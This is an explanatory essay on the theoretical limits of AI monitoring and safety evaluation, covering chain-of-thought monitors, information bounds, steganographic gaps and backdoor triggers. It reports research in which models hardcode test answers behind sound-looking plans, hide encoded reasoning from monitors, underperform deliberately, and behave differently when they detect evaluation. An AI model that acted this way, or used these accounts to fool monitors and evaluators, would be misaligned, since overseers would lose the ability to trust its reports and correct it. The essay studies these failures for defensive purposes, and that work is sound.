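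A stack overflow is a crash that happens when a program's nested function calls use up the memory set aside for them. In the paper's example, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, one whose function calls itself, but the code passes a large matrix "by value", so every call makes a new copy. A matrix of 200 by 200 eight-byte numbers takes 320,000 bytes, so about 25 nested calls fill an 8-megabyte stack. If the code passes the matrix's address instead, each call needs only a few bytes for it. In C++ the two versions can differ by a single ampersand, and there is little reason for a model's plan to mention that detail.

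For most programs, the limit from output uncertainty probably matters less than the table suggests. Even after a detailed plan, a model can vary names, layout and line order, and these choices can easily amount to dozens of bits, while a yes-or-no attribute has at most one bit of uncertainty. In practice, it matters more whether the reasoning fixes the particular choices that the attribute depends on, such as that ampersand.

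Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects rare failures. If a certain plan leads to a stack overflow 1% of the time, a monitor that reads the code is only one percentage point more accurate than one that reads only the plan, even though the first catches every overflow and the second catches none.

### Information about the output but not the attribute

Reasoning can reveal a lot about the output without revealing anything about the attribute. Anwar and colleagues show this by calculating in two ways the information that the reasoning carries about the output and the attribute jointly, I(O, Y; Z | X).

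Starting with the attribute, the total is what the reasoning reveals about Y, plus what it reveals about O once Y is known: I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X). Starting with the output, it is I(O; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | X, O). In the causal model the last term is zero, because the reasoning adds nothing about the attribute once the output is known. Therefore

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right is useful to the monitor. The second is information about features of the output that are unrelated to the attribute.

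Suppose a model writes one of four equally likely programs, each using one of two algorithms and either copying the matrix or passing its address. Only copying causes an overflow. If the model's reasoning names the algorithm but not how the code passes the matrix, it carries one bit about the program. That bit falls entirely in the second term, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can only guess whether the program overflows. If the reasoning instead states how the code passes the matrix but not the algorithm, it still carries one bit about the program, but the monitor can always tell whether the program overflows.

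Reasoning must therefore carry information about the output to provide uplift, but that information is not sufficient. When a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning must carry some information about the output, but it may carry none about the attribute. An explanation that rationalises an answer the model had already chosen also carries information about the output. A yes-or-no attribute accounts for at most one bit, so if reasoning carries 50 bits about a program, at least 49 must be in the second term.

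### Activations and environment state

To include activations, Anwar and colleagues split what happens inside the model into the written reasoning Z and an internal path L, which both influence the output. A monitor that gains the activations improves by at most

Acc(X, Z, L) − Acc(X, Z) ≤ √(2·I(Y; L | X, Z))

The proof is the same as before, and the bound can again be halved.

For a standard language model, however, the right-hand side is often exactly zero. Such a model chooses each word partly at random, but the text so far determines its internal activations. An ideal monitor that knows the network could rerun it on the same prompt and reasoning and get the same activations, apart from rounding differences. The activations therefore contain no information that the text lacks, although they may hold it in a form that is much easier to use.

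There are at least three exceptions. The first is a monitor that sees only part of the text, such as a summary of the reasoning. The second is a monitor that also gets the activations from when the model writes its answer. Each word of the answer is an input to the next step, so these activations reveal nearly all of the output. The third is uncertainty about the network. If an overseer may have received either an honest model or one with a hidden goal, and both write the same text, the overseer can tell them apart only from the activations.

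The proof of the gap bound never uses the causal model. It needs only the fact that the monitor's probabilities before seeing a new input are the average of its probabilities afterwards. For any inputs A and any new input B, then,

0 ≤ Acc(A, B) − Acc(A) ≤ √(I(Y; B | A)/2)

If an ideal monitor already sees the prompt X and the output O, the gain from also inspecting the environment state E is at most √(I(Y; E | X, O)/2), where Y is the attribute it is trying to detect. The gain is zero if the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output. For example, inspecting a server's files can't help an ideal monitor decide whether a program it has already read contains stored answers.

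### Attributes that the output does not settle

Anwar and colleagues doubt that their causal model applies when the attribute being monitored is a property of the computation or of the model itself, such as whether the model knows it is being tested. Intent is a similar case. Suppose a model writes 100 programs with the same security flaw, 90 by accident and 10 deliberately. If the code is identical in both groups, a monitor that reads only code is most accurate when it calls every flaw an accident. It is then 90% accurate but catches no sabotage. If the model's reasoning mentions the flaw beforehand in six of the deliberate cases and none of the accidental ones, a monitor that also reads the reasoning can catch those six and be 96% accurate.

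The ranking can reverse when the monitor is trying to detect intent, because intent comes before the reasoning and the arrow runs from Y to Z. If intent affects the output only through the prompt and the written reasoning, the same data-processing inequality implies that the reasoning is at least as good as the output for every loss function. If intent also affects the output by a route that the reasoning doesn't reflect, neither input is necessarily better for every purpose.

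Deliberate underperformance raises the same difficulty. A model that answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly may know only 60 answers, or it may know 90 and withhold 30. If the wrong answers look the same in both cases, the overseer can't tell which is true from the answers alone, but the model's reasoning may include the plan to withhold. The activations may also help if the overseer doesn't know whether training produced a model that withholds answers.

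*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses an attribute based on what caused an answer. Researchers change the model's input, and the monitor judges whether that change explains the model's success. If the change is a hint that raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, at least 60 of every 80 successes must be due to the hint, but a correct answer may look the same with or without it. The paper's score is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the change, divided by the minimum share the change must have caused, and capped at 1. Here the minimum share is 75%, so a monitor that attributes 60% of successes to the hint scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the monitor picks the right successes, and a monitor that attributes every success to the hint scores 1.

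A real-world consequence depends on the environment as well as the output, so the last step of the model becomes (X, O, E) → Y. For example, the command to restart a server is the same text whether the server is idle or running a hospital's records system. The agent's reasoning shows what the agent believed about the server, but that belief may be wrong, so a monitor needs the environment state to determine what the command interrupted.

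### Adding an input never hurts an ideal monitor

When no single input is enough to determine the attribute, the overseer can supply several. This never makes an ideal monitor worse, by a theorem in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951). The paper treats any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown truth as an experiment. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can achieve any combination of expected losses that the other can. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone who doesn't know the truth could randomly alter the first experiment's results to produce results equivalent to the second's.

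*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) calls such an alteration garbling and gives a short argument for the theorem. Anyone with the better observation can garble it to produce the worse one, then apply any rule for the worse one. They can therefore do at least as well as someone who has only the worse observation.

Discarding an input is a form of garbling. A monitor that receives both reasoning and logs can always ignore the logs, so adding them can't worsen its best possible performance, whatever the base rate and however bad misses and false alarms are. A summary of the reasoning is also a garbling if its writer saw only the reasoning, and so is a log from which someone has deleted entries.

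When the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, the reasoning is a garbling of the output. Someone who had the prompt and the finished program, and knew the model's probabilities, could randomly sample a chain of thought from those that might have preceded that program. The sampled text would be exactly as informative about the attribute as the real reasoning.

Conversely, if one observation is at least as good as another in every decision problem, then the other is a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible truths. Sherman and Stein extended it to any finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. With two possible truths, as for any yes-or-no attribute, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, so one input is better for every purpose only if its ROC curve is nowhere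 below the other's.

Many pairs of inputs fail this test. One example is the rare confession and the faint stylistic habit compared earlier, which both have a total variation distance of 0.1. With no false positives, a monitor can catch 10% of bad cases from the confession but none from the habit. Above a false-positive rate of about 31%, it can catch more from the habit. The confession is the better input for an overseer who can investigate only a few alarms.

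An input that carries more bits can still be less useful. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible states, which could describe an alarm at a data centre. The alarm is false with probability 3/8, due to a faulty update with probability 3/8, and due to an intruder with probability 1/4. The operator can either undo the update or lock the accounts, and gains one point if the response fits the problem, but nothing if the alarm is false. One input carries 0.31 bits about the cause and lets the operator gain 0.5 points on average. A second carries 0.66 bits but allows only 0.375 points, because much of its information helps identify false alarms, for which the choice of response makes no difference.

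Anwar and colleagues apply Blackwell's ordering to training. If training only adds text to a model's reasoning, and the new text carries further information about the output, an ideal monitor is no worse at predicting any attribute of the output. The new text also adds information about at least one yes-or-no attribute, but the theorem doesn't identify which one, so that attribute may be of no interest to the overseer. In practice, training may also remove useful text.

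### Two inputs that are useless alone

Suppose an agent has instructions to delete every file that has another copy and keep every file that doesn't. The monitor has to determine whether the agent broke this rule for a particular file. The output shows whether the agent gave the delete command, and the environment state shows whether the file was the only copy. All four combinations are equally likely.

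| Agent's action (O) | State of the file (E) | Rule broken (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | Has another copy | No |
| Deletes it | Only copy | Yes |
| Keeps it | Has another copy | Yes |
| Keeps it | Only copy | No |

If the monitor sees only that the agent deleted the file, or only that the file was the only copy, the chance of a violation is still one half. Each input alone carries 0 bits about whether a violation occurred and allows 50% accuracy, but together they carry 1 bit and allow 100% accuracy.

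If "deletes" and "has another copy" are each coded as 1, the agent breaks the rule exactly when the two bits differ, a function called exclusive-or. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) describes the whole output bit as synergy, information that exists only in the combination of the two inputs.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) warns that ranking variables by their individual usefulness can discard ones that are valuable in combination, as in an exclusive-or pattern. An overseer who tested the command log alone and then the file records alone would find both worthless and might drop both. The overseer should instead measure the conditional information I(Y; E | X, O), which is 1 bit here, while I(Y; E | X) is zero.

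This complete cancellation requires each bit to be equally likely to be 0 or 1. If 90% of the files have another copy, a monitor that sees only the agent's action can be right 90% of the time by judging every deletion correct and every decision to keep a file wrong. A monitor that sees only the file records still does no better than chance, as long as the agent deletes half of the files that have another copy and half of those that don't.

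A more natural rule forbids deleting a file only when no other copy exists. With fair bits, the agent then breaks the rule in a quarter of cases, so a monitor with neither input scores 75% by never raising an alarm. Each input alone now carries 0.31 bits about whether the agent broke the rule, since a monitor that sees the agent keep the file, or sees that another copy exists, can rule out a violation. But a monitor that sees only the agent's action still can't beat 75% accuracy, because the chance of a violation when the agent deletes the file is only one half. The same limit applies to a monitor that sees only the file records. Accuracy improves only when the monitor gets both inputs, which adds 25 points.

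Combining inputs that seem redundant can also improve detection. In another of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, two measurements each equal the true signal, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. One measurement allows 84% accuracy and the average of the two allows 92%. If both contain the same noise, as two copies of one log would, the second adds nothing.

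## Why do real monitors fall short of the ceiling?

The ideal monitor of a chain of thought has the exact probability that the model will hardcode after writing a given paragraph, and it classifies every program correctly. A real monitor is usually a prompted language model, which can only estimate the probability and the correct classification. Anwar and colleagues therefore split its shortfall into errors in predicting what the model will do and errors in judging whether the result is bad.

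### The information gap and elicitation error

In the formula for the ideal monitor, π is the model's true distribution over outputs and g is the perfect judge. A real monitor has to use substitutes for both:

m̂(Y | X, Z) = E over o ~ q(O | X, Z) of v(Y | X, o)

Here q is the monitor's estimate of what the model will write after this reasoning, and v is the monitor's own judgement of each output. Let ε be the average KL divergence, in nats, from the ideal monitor's probabilities to the real monitor's. Anwar and colleagues prove that

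Acc(ideal) − Acc(real) ≤ √(2ε)

ε ≤ E[KL(π‖q)] + E[KL(g‖v)]

In the second line, the first average is the information gap and the second is the elicitation error. Their sum is the divergence between the true joint distribution of outputs and labels and the monitor's version of it. Keeping only the labels can't increase this divergence, which gives the inequality.

One of the paper's coding problems illustrates an information gap. The task is to remove any tuples nested inside a given tuple. The model's reasoning describes the right method, going through the elements and skipping the nested ones, but its code just returns stored answers for the two visible tests. The monitor read a sound plan and passed it. Training had rewarded this model for getting past the monitor. Even if the model now usually hardcodes answers after writing such a plan, the monitor interprets the plan as if an honest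 programmer had written it.

Elicitation error would occur if the monitor predicted the two if-statements but accepted them, perhaps because they were described as "special cases" in the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues include two known failures in this category, in which monitors are misled by rationalisations or follow instructions planted in the text they read. An ambiguous definition of the attribute can also cause elicitation error, for example if the official labels count accidental bugs as hacks and the monitor doesn't.

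An overseer can often tell the errors apart by giving the monitor the finished code. If the monitor judges the code correctly but fails when it sees only the reasoning, it probably judges outputs well. Then either it predicts the output badly from the reasoning, or the reasoning doesn't contain the answer.

For example, the model hardcodes in seven out of ten runs after the paragraph about the Euclidean algorithm. Suppose a monitor recognises hardcoded programs perfectly but puts the chance of one at 40%. It passes the submission and is right 30% of the time, whereas the ideal monitor flags it and is right 70% of the time, so the first monitor loses 40 percentage points of accuracy. If the model can write only one hardcoded program and one genuine one, the information gap is 0.184 nats, and the bound allows a loss of up to 61 points. A monitor that put the chance at 60% would flag the submission,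 as the ideal monitor does, and lose no accuracy.

The earlier bounds on uplift could be halved, but this one can't, because a monitor that picks the less likely answer loses the full difference between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a hack is 55% and the monitor's estimate is just under 50%. The monitor answers "no hack" and is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 10 points. Here ε is 0.005 nats, which makes the bound 10 points as well.

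For real programs, though, the split usually gives a bound too loose to be useful, because the information gap counts every detail of the output, relevant or not. If the model always uses one style of variable names and the monitor assigns equal probability to 16 styles, that adds 2.8 nats to the total, and the bound excludes nothing once the total reaches 0.5. The split is more useful for diagnosing a monitor than for predicting its accuracy.

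Anwar and colleagues also produced an information gap deliberately. They trained a small model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and rewarded it when it reached the right answer but a monitor reading its reasoning predicted that the answer would be wrong. The monitor came to reject almost every chain of thought, although the model still answered nearly 60% of the equations correctly. The monitor was therefore right only about 40% of the time, and would have done better by always predicting success. The model had mostly done steps internally instead of writing them down. In some later runs, with an added reward for reasoning that predicted the answer, it also wrote mistakes into its working, which it ignored but the monitor did not.

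An overseer can shrink the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning paired with what the model then did. It can shrink elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it longer to think, or asking it a better question. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which are still poor at encoding their reasoning. Inferring from this that information gaps are rare may be too optimistic, since the nested-tuple plan was not encoded.

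### The model as its own monitor

A model's own predictions of its outputs are the distribution π, so a monitor that uses the model itself to make these predictions doesn't have to estimate π. In that case q = π and the information gap is zero, leaving only the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues use this result to explain an experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to write encoded reasoning was the best monitor of that reasoning.

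The result assumes that the model processes its reasoning the same way when monitoring as when acting. A prompt such as "check this transcript for cheating" may change what the model would write next, and q would then differ from π.

It also does nothing to make the model's verdicts honest. A model may predict that it will hardcode and still report that the submission looks genuine, either because it treats hardcoding as acceptable or because it is trying to avoid detection. This is elicitation error, and it can be large. If the model assigns a 1% chance of a hack to programs that are all hacks, the error is 4.6 nats.

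An overseer can avoid relying on the model's honesty by having a different judge, one they trust, evaluate what the model writes. They can stop the model after its reasoning, have it write the next step 20 times in a sandbox, and give the results to the judge. If the judge finds that 14 of them hardcode, the overseer has a fair estimate of the true 70% rate. This still assumes that the model behaves in the sandbox as it would in the real run. The sampling is worth doing mainly before the model acts, since afterwards the judge can read the real output.

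### Information that a monitor can use

Mutual information measures what the evidence reveals to a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. They carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode them, but they may be worthless to the people who intercepted them.

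To measure what a limited reader can get, Xu and colleagues fix a class V of allowed predictors, which here are monitors. Each monitor f reads the evidence Z and assigns probabilities to the values of the attribute Y. Its log loss is the average of −log f[Z](Y), which is low when it gives high probability to the truth. The remaining uncertainty for the class is the lowest log loss that any of its members can achieve:

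H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log f[Z](Y)]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for monitors that receive no evidence. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

The class V must allow a monitor to ignore the evidence, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and if V contains only linear predictors with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that an ordinary regression explains. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that computing usable information requires training only two models, one with the evidence and one without.

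The value for a single case can be negative, although the average can't. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a negative value as a case where the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. This may happen when a monitor reads a persuasive excuse for a hack.

Processing the evidence can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Suppose half of all programs are hardcoded, and every program comes with a two-digit note. In the plain copy of the note, the first digit is a random 0 or 1, and the second is 1 if the program is hardcoded and 0 if not. In the scrambled copy, the second digit is flipped whenever the first is 1. Anyone who reads both digits can undo the flip, so each copy carries exactly 1 bit about whether the program is hardcoded.

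Now let V be the monitors that can read only one digit. They get the full 1 bit from the plain copy and can be right every time. Each digit of the scrambled copy is random on its own, so they get 0 bits from it and their accuracy is 50%. Unscrambling the note raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues point out that, under a standard public-key cipher, the plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, but readers can use almost none of the information in the encrypted text until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the apparent paradox partly to classical information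 theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

### How a reader of reasoning can beat a reader of code

For attributes that depend only on the prompt and the output, the code is the better input for an ideal monitor, but a sentence such as "I'll store the expected answers" can be more useful to a real one. The finished program settles whether the answers are stored, but a monitor may have to trace thousands of lines to find out, while the sentence takes a second to read.

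Anwar and colleagues give a condition for this reversal in terms of log loss. Suppose the best monitor in a class has a loss of 0.69 nats from the prompt alone, 0.50 with the code and 0.30 with the reasoning. The code then provides 0.19 nats of usable information and the reasoning provides 0.39, which gives the reasoning an advantage of 0.20. The monitors in use are a little worse than the best in their class, say by 0.05 nats for the monitor that reads the reasoning and 0.10 for the one that reads the code. Their losses are 0.35 and 0.60, so the monitor that reads the reasoning has the lower loss, by 0.25 nats.

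The published condition guarantees a lead of only 0.05 nats here because it subtracts both monitors' shortfalls from the advantage. It should subtract only the shortfall of the monitor that reads the reasoning, since the other monitor's shortfall widens that lead.

The rule that more evidence never hurts is also less reliable for a limited monitor. The best monitor in a class can ignore an unhelpful input, but the deployed monitor may fail to identify which input to ignore. Anwar and colleagues note that when training adds text to a model's reasoning, the reasoning may also be harder for a limited monitor to interpret.

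### The steganographic gap

The classical way to detect steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, is to compare a suspect text with the known distribution of innocent texts. No such reference exists for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which ones are innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at what readers can do with the text.

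They compare two readers. The Receiver understands any hidden content, and when the concern is a model's private reasoning, the Receiver is the model itself. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the encoding. An auditor picks a question with a known answer Y and gives both readers the question's context X, first without the suspect text Z and then with it. The auditor also chooses a score, such as accuracy, that need not be log loss. For a class V of readers, the usable information is then

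I_V(Z → Y | X) = (best expected score with X and Z) − (best expected score with X alone)

When the score is accuracy, this is the uplift from Z for the best reader in the class. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, the share of the text's usefulness to the Receiver that the Sentinel can't access. In one experiment, models tracked a coin through a series of flips, and some had learned private words for heads and tails in training. One model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points. A second model, which knew only some of the words, gained 37 points from the same text, so the gap was 15 points and the normalised gap was 0.29. For a model that knew none of the words, the normalised gap was 0.92. When a model read its own reasoning as both Receiver and Sentinel, the gap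 was about zero.

The researchers planted the hidden content in these tests because current models have only slight steganographic ability. The results show that the measure responds correctly to known encodings, but not how often models hide content on their own. In a second test, the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in the Sentinel's copy of the reasoning. When the same model served as both Receiver and Sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

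The gap compares how much the reasoning improves the Receiver's and the Sentinel's answers, so a Sentinel can have a negative gap and still give fewer right answers than the Receiver. A smaller Sentinel had a negative gap when little of the text was scrambled, because it did so much worse than the Receiver without the reasoning that it gained more from reading it.

The gap also depends on the auditor's question. When the researchers scrambled the words but left the numbers intact, the Sentinel could still work out the answers to maths problems, and the gap was close to zero. The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated, because that information was in the scrambled words.

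In another test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write encoded reasoning about a backdoor in a program, and asked each reader to recover the secret input that triggers it. For every Sentinel they tried, the gap grew as the fine-tuning continued. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, so a model that is more capable in general isn't always better at reading a particular text. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that the newer model's stricter guardrails may interfere with decoding.

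A further experiment shows how easily an auditor can underestimate a Sentinel. The researchers trained models to write loan summaries that covertly signalled the decision in one of six ways, and to read the signal back with 100% accuracy. A Sentinel trained on ordinary summaries could reach only about 70% from the applicant's finances. Across the six signals, the gap between the models' accuracy and the Sentinel's ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly an artefact, because the summaries' unfamiliar style led the Sentinel to accept applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers asked the Sentinel to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. The rewriting added no information about the loan, so the gain in usable information came purely from processing.

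### What the gap can miss

The gap agrees with the classical theory in a special case. Suppose that half of the texts contain hidden content, the auditor asks which ones do, the Receiver always knows, and the Sentinel has unlimited computing power. The Receiver's accuracy is then 1, a gain of 1/2 over guessing. The Sentinel's best accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between texts with and without hidden content, so it gains TV/2. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV. It is largest when the two kinds of text are statistically identical, so no one could tell them apart by inspecting the text alone.

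Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues also prove two incompleteness theorems about hidden content that leaves the gap at exactly zero. Both theorems assume that the Receiver and Sentinel differ only in access to a secret key, and that the encryption is perfect.

One theorem shows that an audit can miss hidden content because it leaves out a fact about the environment. Suppose the hidden content is a single bit that indicates whether the answer to the auditor's question matches such a fact, for example whether a server is live. Without that fact, the bit is useless even to the Receiver, so the gap is zero. Once the model can see whether the server is live, it can combine that fact with the bit to get the answer, as with the file deletions, where the command and the file record were each useless alone. The theorem guarantees that such a text, question and missing fact exist for any audit context, as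 long as the Sentinel couldn't already answer perfectly once it had the fact. An auditor who tests an agent without its usual web access or files may be leaving out the information that gives the hidden content its meaning.

The other theorem shows that for any finite list of audit questions, some text has a gap of zero on all of them and a gap of 50 points on a question outside the list. In the proof, the text hides a random bit unrelated to any listed question, and the outside question asks about that bit. Still, hidden content escapes the audit only if it is useless for every question on the list. Adding questions can only reduce what escapes, so an auditor whose questions cover the dangerous uses gets real protection.

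The gap can be positive even when nothing is hidden, if the Sentinel is weaker than the Receiver. In the paper's example, the text is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A Receiver that applies the right threshold is correct 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that can only give one fixed answer is correct 50% of the time. This 19-point gap comes entirely from the Sentinel's limitations. Auditors can check for this by trying several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of hidden content.

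A dishonest Receiver could also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly on the auditor's question. To avoid suspicion, it would have to perform about as well as the Sentinel, so auditors can make this harder by keeping their choice of Sentinel secret.

### Ceilings for limited monitors

A ceiling computed from mutual information holds for every monitor, but it can be far above what any feasible monitor achieves. For the scrambled note, the ceiling is 100%, while monitors that read one digit can't beat 50%. For well-encrypted text, the gap between the ceiling and what monitors achieve may remain however much computing power an overseer can realistically use. A high ceiling is therefore no evidence that detection will work.

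A ceiling computed from usable information is closer to what monitors achieve in practice, but it applies only to the chosen class of monitors. For example, a monitor that reads both digits goes from 50% to 100%. In the more realistic coin-tracking experiments, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues made the Sentinel think for longer about the same reasoning text, without changing its training. It worked out the private words more often, and the gap shrank.

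Tests with today's models measure only what those models can detect, so they cannot show that no monitor could detect a given misbehaviour. Stored transcripts do not lose information over time, so a stronger monitor may later find misbehaviour that an earlier one missed.

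## When do a monitor's inputs hold no trace of the problem?

A stronger monitor can find a problem that an earlier one missed only if the evidence contains some trace of it, and sometimes there is none. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails line the bridge. One version of the agent always takes the safe path. Another version also tries to save steps, so it takes a shortcut through the lava when the guardrails are missing. The guardrails are never missing in the tests, but they are missing in half of the layouts the agent meets afterwards. Both versions therefore behave identically in every test, and another million layouts with guardrails would not help anyone tell them apart.

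Let P₀ be the distribution of the evidence from a safe system and P₁ the distribution from an unsafe one. If P₀ and P₁ are equal, any alarm rule flags safe and unsafe systems equally often. For example, a monitor that flags 30% of unsafe systems also flags 30% of safe ones. If safe and unsafe systems are equally common, the monitor is right half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

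Santos-Grueiro states this as a theorem about AI evaluation. The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption that the two systems agree on everything the evaluator tests. A more informative corollary uses the fact that a system can treat tests and real use differently only if it can tell them apart. Suppose tests and real cases are equally common, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the system sees and whether it is being tested. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I). In the lava example, I is 0.216 nats, so the bound is 66 percentage points, while the largest difference actually possible is 50. If the tests were realistic enough that the system could tell them from real use with at most 60% accuracy, with equally strong evidence in every case, the bound would be about 20 points. This is tighter but still far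 too loose to rule out a rare catastrophe.

Even a small language model can learn such conditional behaviour. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

### The two-hypothesis argument

Usually the two distributions differ slightly. Le Cam's method, a standard tool in statistics, converts a small difference into a minimum error rate.

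An evaluator's true-positive rate, like any monitor's, can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁. Its false-positive and miss rates therefore sum to at least 1 − TV, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves. At least one of the two rates must then be (1 − TV)/2 or more, so the evaluator errs with at least that probability on at least one of the two systems.

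*On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) gives this result as the simplest version of Le Cam's inequality. The result also applies when the evaluator thinks more than two systems are possible. A method that works for every system must work for these two, so a bound for the pair is also a bound for the whole class.

The argument extends to evaluators who report a number, such as the expected harm in deployment. Suppose the true values for the two systems are a distance D apart. The distances from any reported number to the two true values add up to at least D. If the evidence is equally likely from either system, the error averaged over the two systems is therefore at least D/2. In general, the two evidence distributions share 1 − TV of their probability, so the average error is at least (D/2)(1 − TV).

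### A context that tests rarely include

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, applies the method to a system that misbehaves only in a particular context, the trigger. Take a coding agent that works honestly except on payment software, where it inserts security flaws. The evaluator sees only prompts and outputs, which is what "black-box" means. The symbols are:

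- ε, the share of test cases that contain the trigger.
- δ, the share of deployment cases that contain it.
- m, the number of tests, which the evaluator draws at random.
- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the average harm per case without and with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- L = |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|, the harm gap. (Here L does not stand for activations.)

The expected harm per deployment case is ℓ₀ for a safe system and δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀ for the unsafe one, so the two values are δL apart. The systems behave identically unless a test contains the trigger, and the chance that none of the m tests does is (1 − ε)^m. The TV between the two sets of test results is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the systems, the evaluator's expected error is at least

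(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If mε is at most 1/6, the last factor is at least 5/6, and the error is at least (5/24)δL.

Suppose payment software appears in 1 of 10,000 test cases and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests. The chance that no test includes it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Suppose also that a bank deploys the agent, that payment software makes up 20% of the bank's cases, and that an unsafe agent causes a harm of 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest. The expected harm is 0.2 for the unsafe agent and 0 for a safe one. By the (5/24)δL formula, the evaluator's estimate is off by at least about 0.042.

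The true minimum is about twice that. Srivastava's proof counts only reports on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two values, so it has D/4 where the argument above has D/2. The stronger bound is (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, or 9.0 points here. An evaluator who knows the two candidate values can reach this bound exactly by reporting 10% if no test contains payment software, and the right value if one does. This works because Srivastava assumes that safe and unsafe outputs never coincide on a trigger case, so a single trigger case shows which value is right.

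On average, the evaluator needs 10,000 tests to encounter the first trigger case, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. If the flaw is noticeable in only a tenth of trigger cases, the evaluator needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of noticing it. Srivastava's published bound gets smaller when the flaw is harder to notice, but it should not, because weaker evidence can't make an evaluator more accurate.

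### Evaluators who choose their tests

An evaluator who suspects payment software can simply test the agent on it. Srivastava therefore considers an adaptive evaluator, who picks each test in the light of earlier results. To defeat this evaluator, the proof selects the trigger inputs at random, so that every possible input has probability ε of being one and earlier results give no hint about the next. The chance of finding a trigger in m tests is then at most mε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

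(εL/4)(1 − mε)

The minimum error is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. This bound contains ε where the earlier one has δ because triggers scattered at random are as rare in deployment as in testing. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and L = 1, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. An evaluator who ran no tests and reported zero harm would be off by about 1 in 10,000. Errors this small matter only for very severe harms or very large deployments.

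The passive bound covers large risks but assumes the evaluator doesn't search, while the adaptive bound allows searching but covers only tiny risks. Srivastava uses a cryptographic assumption to cover large risks even when the evaluator searches. A trigger input has two parts that match under a secret function. Whoever controls the deployment can produce matching parts and put them in every case, but an evaluator without the secret can't feasibly produce any. No efficient evaluator then does noticeably better than guessing. The result fails if the evaluator can compute the function.

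A trigger doesn't need cryptography to defeat an evaluator who sees only outputs. A long random password would also work, since even a million guesses at a 128-bit password have essentially no chance of success. In both cases, somebody has to plant the trigger and then supply it in deployment. These are cases of deliberate sabotage, so we can infer little from them about a bad habit that a model happened to learn in training.

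### How much do internals help?

Suppose the evaluator also has a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations and reports whether the trigger is active. Let γ be its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Srivastava's white-box theorem gives a number of samples that suffices to estimate the expected harm to within t, with a probability of failure of at most η:

(18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

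For a probe with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, γ is 0.85. The evaluator then needs about 54,600 deployment cases and as many test cases to estimate the harm to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure.

The rarity of the trigger in tests still matters, although the formula doesn't contain ε. The proof has an error on this point. The method estimates the harm per trigger case from the test cases that the probe flags. When the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 tests, about 998 of every 1,000 flags are false alarms, and the published correction for them is wrong. It would put the harm per trigger case at about 0.002 when the true value is 1, however many tests there are. A valid correction would need a fair number of real trigger cases, and the tests contain hardly any.

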